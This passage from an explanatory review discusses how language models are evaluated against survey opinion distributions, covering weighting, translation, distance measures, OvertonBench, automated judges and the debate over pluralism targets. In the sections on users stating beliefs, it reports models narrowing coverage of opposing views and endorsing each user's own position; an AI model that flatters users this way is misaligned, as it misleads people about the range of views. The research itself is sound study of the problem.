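Scoring each group separately would reveal errors that cancel out across groups, but smaller groups have less reliable targets. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 people, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. For a group of 300, the margin would be about 6.6 points if weighting had a similar effect. A group defined by age, sex and religion together might have only a few dozen respondents. SimBench requires at least 300 people per group in its large surveys and doesn't combine traits.

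All five models that Hu and colleagues tested on specific groups scored lower on those groups than on the general population. The average drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. Sampling error explains some of the drop. On the A/B/C question, replacing a sample of 3,000 people with one of 300 would lower a perfect model's score by about 5 points. It would lower the score of a model as inaccurate as Claude 3.7 by less than half a point, because sampling error adds little to a distance that is already large. The drop for religious practice is therefore real, but it probably overstates the usual difficulty, since Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most.

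Survey weights can change the target by more than the margin of error. Suppose half of a population is young but only 30% of respondents are, and that 80% of young people and 40% of older people choose A. The unweighted share choosing A is 52%, but the population's share is 60%, so a model that matched the raw data would be off by 8 points. Santurkar and colleagues used weights, and Hu and colleagues used them where applicable, but the formula for GlobalOpinionQA uses unweighted counts within each country.

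Weights correct only for the characteristics pollsters adjust for. The 2026 Pew survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, after counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. If those people hold different views from respondents of the same age, sex and education, the target is wrong by an amount the margin of error doesn't include.

### The language of the question

Surveys in most countries use local languages, but evaluators often give models an English version. SimBench uses English throughout so that a model's skill in other languages doesn't affect its score. The respondents and the model then answer differently worded questions, so some of the measured distance may come from the translation.

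Two studies disagree about whether asking questions in the local language brings a model's answers closer to those of local people. Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues found an improvement in over 82% of 240 comparisons covering ten countries. For example, asking GPT-4 in Chinese raised its score for China from 0.815 to 0.853. Durmus and colleagues used option probabilities from one model, and their questions were translated by a language model and checked by native speakers. Liu and colleagues had newer models state percentages and used the survey's official translations. Because the studies differ in all these ways, their results don't show whether they disagree because newer models respond better to language or because the answers were measured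 differently.

### How the measure and the baseline change the verdict

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using human translators. They measured the effect of local languages on religious questions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and with the *Hellinger distance*, √(½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²), which also runs from 0 to 1. Switching from English to Sinhala for Sri Lanka reduced the mismatch for Google's Gemma 3 by almost a third as measured by the divergence (0.47 to 0.32), but by very little as measured by the Hellinger distance (0.49 to 0.47). For a Llama model in Taiwan, the divergence fell from 0.88 to 0.81 and the Hellinger distance stayed at 0.86.

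The choice of baseline can change the conclusion even when the measure stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, two of its highest scores. They then calculated how well the average of all countries' answers would match each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did, but it matched Chile less well than the average did. Chilean opinion is close to the world average, so a high score for Chile is easier to get.

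Some conclusions don't depend on the measure. Wu and colleagues compared their method with others using the Jensen-Shannon distance, the Wasserstein distance, and a mixture that used the Wasserstein distance only for ordered options. They reached the same conclusions with all three. Once an evaluator has the distributions, reporting two measures with different weaknesses takes almost no extra work, and it shows whether a result depends on the choice of measure.

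### Describing a view, holding it and acting on it

A good survey score shows that a model's answers are descriptively accurate for a stated population, set of questions and way of obtaining the answers. It does not show that the model holds the views it describes or will act on them. The prompts are often only requests for a description. For example, "How would someone from Russia respond?" is a factual question about Russians, and a model could answer it perfectly whatever its own tendencies.

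Asking for the model's own view doesn't solve the problem. When Durmus and colleagues asked "Do you personally believe" that sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model gave 67.3% probability to "depends on the situation". In a written answer, it chose that option and added that it had no personal beliefs on such issues. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but don't regard models as having opinions of their own. They also describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding misrepresentation, not a benchmark to optimise.

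An evaluator has to observe a model's decisions to find out whether it acts on what it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and chose what to do about the same patient in another. If the stated probability contains everything the model's decision relies on, then adding the decision to that probability shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The model's choices should also shift consistently towards treatment as the stated probability rises.

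The decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which is encouraging for stated probabilities about facts. The first test has no direct equivalent for opinions, because there is no true diagnosis to predict, but an evaluator could adapt the second. If a model states that it favours car-free streets, the evaluator can ask it in separate conversations to draft transport plans and check whether the plans restrict cars more often than those of a model that states the opposite view.

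## What should the target be for questions about values?

Survey shares are a convenient target, but reproducing them is only one of the things a model could do when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a stated population does. It has *Overton pluralism*, the aim for which Fu and colleagues trained their models, if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It has *steerable pluralism* if it can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user names, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

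### One policy question, three scores

Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical city where 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. The example shows how much these aims differ. The table gives three models' scores on each aim. A reply that lays out all three positions counts as a fourth outcome, which no resident chose.

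| Model | Distance from residents' shares | Positions covered in one reply | Replies that argue for the position the user names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for one position at random, in the residents' shares | 0 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Lays out all three positions every time | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Argues for the position the user names, or for broad expansion if the user names none | 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 100% |

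Each model does perfectly on one score and poorly on the other two. The aims are partly compatible, since a developer could build a model that behaves differently depending on the request. But when someone simply asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets, a reply can't both argue for one position and treat all three equally.

A test of whether a model follows a perspective has to check that its answers move toward that perspective, not only that they change. Suppose 60% of residents over 65 want to keep the streets as they are. A model gives that answer 50% of the time when the prompt names no perspective, and 95% of the time when asked to answer as an older resident. Its distance from older residents rises from 0.10 to 0.35. Wu and Bodhwani subtract the new distance from the old one, which gives −0.25 here. The score is negative because the model's answers, though they changed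 a lot, ended up further from those of older residents. If the user names a value instead of a group, there may be no survey to compare with, and someone has to judge whether the reply follows from that value.

### A proper score can't choose its target

A proper score rewards a model for matching q, whatever q is. Suppose 70% of people give a false answer to a factual question and 30% give the true one. If q is the distribution of people's answers, a model that always gives the true answer has a Brier regret of 0.98, and a model that copies the public has 0. If q puts all its probability on the true answer, the two regrets swap. Another strictly proper score would change the size of the penalties but not which model does better in either case, and more data would only make q more precise.

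The target should depend on the model's purpose. Wu and Bodhwani give three examples: a model that estimates public opinion, a tool for public debate that gives extra prominence to neglected arguments, and a policy that favours the group a system serves worst. No single target is best for all three, so an evaluator has to say whether a model is meant to estimate the human distribution or deliberately change it. Coverage scores require a similar choice, because someone has to list the views a reply should cover.

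### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took that list from the public. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 are about contested political issues such as gun control and 45 are about other matters of value, such as religion, work and family. The 1,208 participants were representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and each answered three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

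A clustering program uses the votes to identify viewpoints. It groups people who agree and disagree with the same statements, so similar wording can't put opposite opinions in one group. It chooses the number of groups separately for each question. A viewpoint counts as represented if the people in its group give the reply an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The score is the share of viewpoints that a reply represents, averaged over the questions.

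A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The gun control question produced six views. A reply that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

| Model | All questions | Political questions | Other questions | All questions, weighted |
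|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

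The overall scores, adjusted for question difficulty, run from 0.35 to just over 0.41. A reply that represented exactly one view per question would score 0.17. On the weighted score, a reply that represented only the most common view would get 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether a reply represents it. If so, a perfect score may be impossible. There is also no reference score for a careful overview written by a person.

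The ranking of the models is much less certain than the finding that their average score is low. About 60 people answered each question, and on average just over half of them held the most common view, which leaves about four people for each of the other views. With groups that small, one unusually generous or strict rater can decide whether a group counts as represented. Over all 60 questions, only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average of the eight models. The ranking also depends on the type of question, since DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

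Pooling the models helps but doesn't cover every view. The score rises to 0.69 if a view counts as represented when any of the eight replies represents it. Some of that rise is luck, because each small group had eight chances to reach an average of 4.

### The automated judge and political neutrality

Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. They gave it what each participant had written and how they had rated other models' replies. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's other ratings.

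The benchmark's main result for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between model scores based on human ratings and scores based on the judge's predictions. That figure comes from replacing the human ratings for one model at a time and keeping them for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only 0.26. Most of the disagreement is about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The judge may be good enough to show a developer whether a large change helped, but its scores are weak evidence about which of several similar models represents more views.

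Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with those from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of replies to the same 15 questions. Models that represented more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between the score and perceived neutrality. This could happen if a bland centrist reply seems neutral but leaves out most positions. With only seven models, though, unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. The result is better evidence that neutrality and coverage are different things than that one comes at the expense of the other.

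### When the user states a belief

OvertonBench's questions are worded neutrally, but real users often reveal their own views. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, using a method called PluralEval. They collected 1,200 Reddit threads about economics, politics and personal conflicts, split the comments into single claims and grouped the claims that made the same point. A language model then checked which of these points appeared in other models' replies.

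When the prompt revealed the user's belief, the replies covered fewer of the crowd's views, and coverage of opposing views fell most. The models also became worse at judging what other people think. In threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% after the user had stated a belief.

The language model that checked the replies agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 test pairs. Most of its errors came from accepting a similar but different opinion as a match, so the coverage scores are probably too high in absolute terms. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, and it should matter less when the same model is compared with and without a stated belief. Reddit's users are not representative of the public, so the list of views also has gaps.

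One of the paper's reviewers objected that the main test counts views across several replies, but a user normally sees only one. A model that argued for a different view each time could score well without showing any user a range of views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) denies that pluralism is primarily a property of a model's total output, because a model can look pluralistic across a population and still agree with every individual user. Suppose each resident of the city mentions their own position on car-free streets and the model endorses it. The model's replies split 50/30/20, so their distance from public opinion is 0, but the model has not given any resident a case for another position.

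### Topics and perspectives in book reviews

A model can also mention everything people mention but combine it differently. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* distinguishes what reviews mention from how they combine it, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, the researchers grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into clusters called aspects. They then counted the aspects in each review and sorted the reviews into five groups with similar counts, called perspectives.

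Coverage of aspects was a poor guide to coverage of perspectives. When each review had to come from a different invented person, a small Gemini 2.5 model covered 98% of the aspects but only 34% of the perspectives. GPT-4.1 mini covered 66% of the aspects and 50% of the perspectives. Held-out human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives.

In this study, a "perspective" is more a pattern of emphasis than a verdict on the book. For example, one aspect cluster, about lists of books that everyone should read, contained both praise and complaints that the book didn't deserve its place. The grouping also used counts instead of proportions, so a long review and a short one could land in different groups even if the reviewers agreed. The study is good evidence that a list of topics can overstate how much of human opinion a model reproduces, but the exact percentages depend on these choices.

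### Variety between replies and within them

Training can make a model's replies more alike while making each one cover more viewpoints. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied this with 434 controversial yes/no questions. They drew five replies per question from each of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and used GPT-4 to sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both and did so more consistently from one reply to the next. The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long, and the average word overlap between replies to the same question was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the base model.

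If training reduces variety between replies but increases it within them, a distributional score would count the change as a serious failure and embedding diversity would probably fall, but a score for Overton pluralism would count it as an improvement. An evaluator who reports only that training reduced diversity may therefore have missed the increase within replies.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. On a second set of questions, they looked for content that appeared only in the base model's replies, and GPT-4 rated most of the replies with such content as unhelpful. This answers the worry that training suppresses content the base model could produce, at least for a small model from 2023. The comparison included no human answers, so it can't reveal views missing from both models' replies. Covering two sides also falls well short of the roughly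 eight views per question that OvertonBench found on average, and models newer than Llama 2 represented well under half of those views.

### Should a model match the population?

The main argument for matching is that AI systems should represent the diversity of human values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues make this argument and object that standard training treats disagreement as noise around an average preference. Jo also aims for distributional pluralism, but grants that the other two aims may be equally valuable in other settings. Jo prefers data on how a population answers each question to general assumptions about that population, such as its ratio of Democrats to Republicans.

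A measured target also leaves less room for someone to shape a model's opinions unnoticed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that training on human preferences aligns a model with a particular group of annotators, which may over-represent some demographics. If the target is a published survey, outsiders can check whom the pollster asked and how those people answered. But someone still chooses the population, the wording and the date. For car-free streets, surveys of residents, commuters and shopkeepers could give three different targets. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whose opinions a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match.

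The obvious objection is that a view's popularity doesn't justify it. Even if half of the residents want more car-free streets, it doesn't follow that the city should build them. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) add that many common views are false or harmful. For example, the typical respondent in rich countries underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Where bribery is normal, matching local preferences would push a model towards helping users arrange informal payments. Kazeev and Phan therefore want models to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, and would allow pluralism only within those limits.

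Their argument is strong for questions of fact and for requests to help with wrongdoing. It is weaker for car-free streets, where all three positions are lawful and people can agree on the facts but rank access and air quality differently. Kazeev and Phan accept Overton and steerable pluralism for such trade-offs. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues concede that a model that matches a population will repeat a harmful opinion more often the more common that opinion is, and they suggest restricting the target to reasonable answers. This would prevent much of the harm, but someone would have to decide which answers are reasonable, and matching was meant to avoid that.

 

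Another objection to matching is that someone who asks only once gets an answer picked at random from the distribution. Two neighbours may put the same question to a model that matches the share of residents who hold each view, and one may hear a case for broad expansion while the other hears a case for changing nothing. A correct average over thousands of conversations doesn't help either of them. The objection doesn't apply to a simulated survey, whose user sees the whole sample. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that matching is useful for social simulation but may amplify a society's existing biases when a model is supposed to guide people.

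### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Presenting the range of views keeps chance from deciding which one a user sees, and it is fairer to people who hold minority views. In the unweighted OvertonBench score, leaving out a view held by 5% of people lowers the score as much as leaving out one held by 61%. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues add that a model that gives a single answer may have picked it arbitrarily or with bias, and that seeing several answers encourages people to deliberate.

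If the target is a range of reasonable answers, someone must decide which views belong in it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. These two tests can conflict because a view's popularity may not match the evidence for it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest setting the range with polls that require a minimum level of support, expert annotators or rules set from above. They acknowledge that expert annotation is hard to scale and that a badly drawn range leads to false balance. One question used by Lake and colleagues is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and their measure rates a reply as more pluralistic if it presents both sides.

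Giving each view equal space can mislead readers even when every view is reasonable. A reader who sees one paragraph on a position held by 61% of people and another on a position held by 5% may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer has, but they warn that language models have difficulty with this, and tests by Meister and colleagues confirmed it.

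Equal weighting also depends on how finely the evaluator divides opinion. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence although nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a reply about car-free streets covers two of three positions, omitting the residents who want no change. If the evaluator splits "expand with exemptions" into exemptions for deliveries and exemptions for disabled drivers, and the reply mentions both, it covers three of four. The weighted score is 0.80 either way, but under weighting a reply loses little for omitting a small minority, which equal weighting was meant to prevent.

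### Following one perspective, or using many models

Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the perspective. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues defend it as a way to make models useful to people who don't share the default values, which in many models lean towards those of wealthy, liberal Americans. It needs limits, since a developer may not want a model to adopt a hateful perspective on request. Broad labels for perspectives also encourage the stereotyping that appeared in the survey results. Users who always ask for their own perspective will learn little about other perspectives.

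*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions the assumption behind most of this work that a single AI system should represent diverse views. It favours an ecosystem in which authority over AI comes from many different sources. A religious community and a city council could then each govern a model that follows its own norms. Either model might do badly on OvertonBench, and a benchmark that tests one model at a time would not measure the variety between them.
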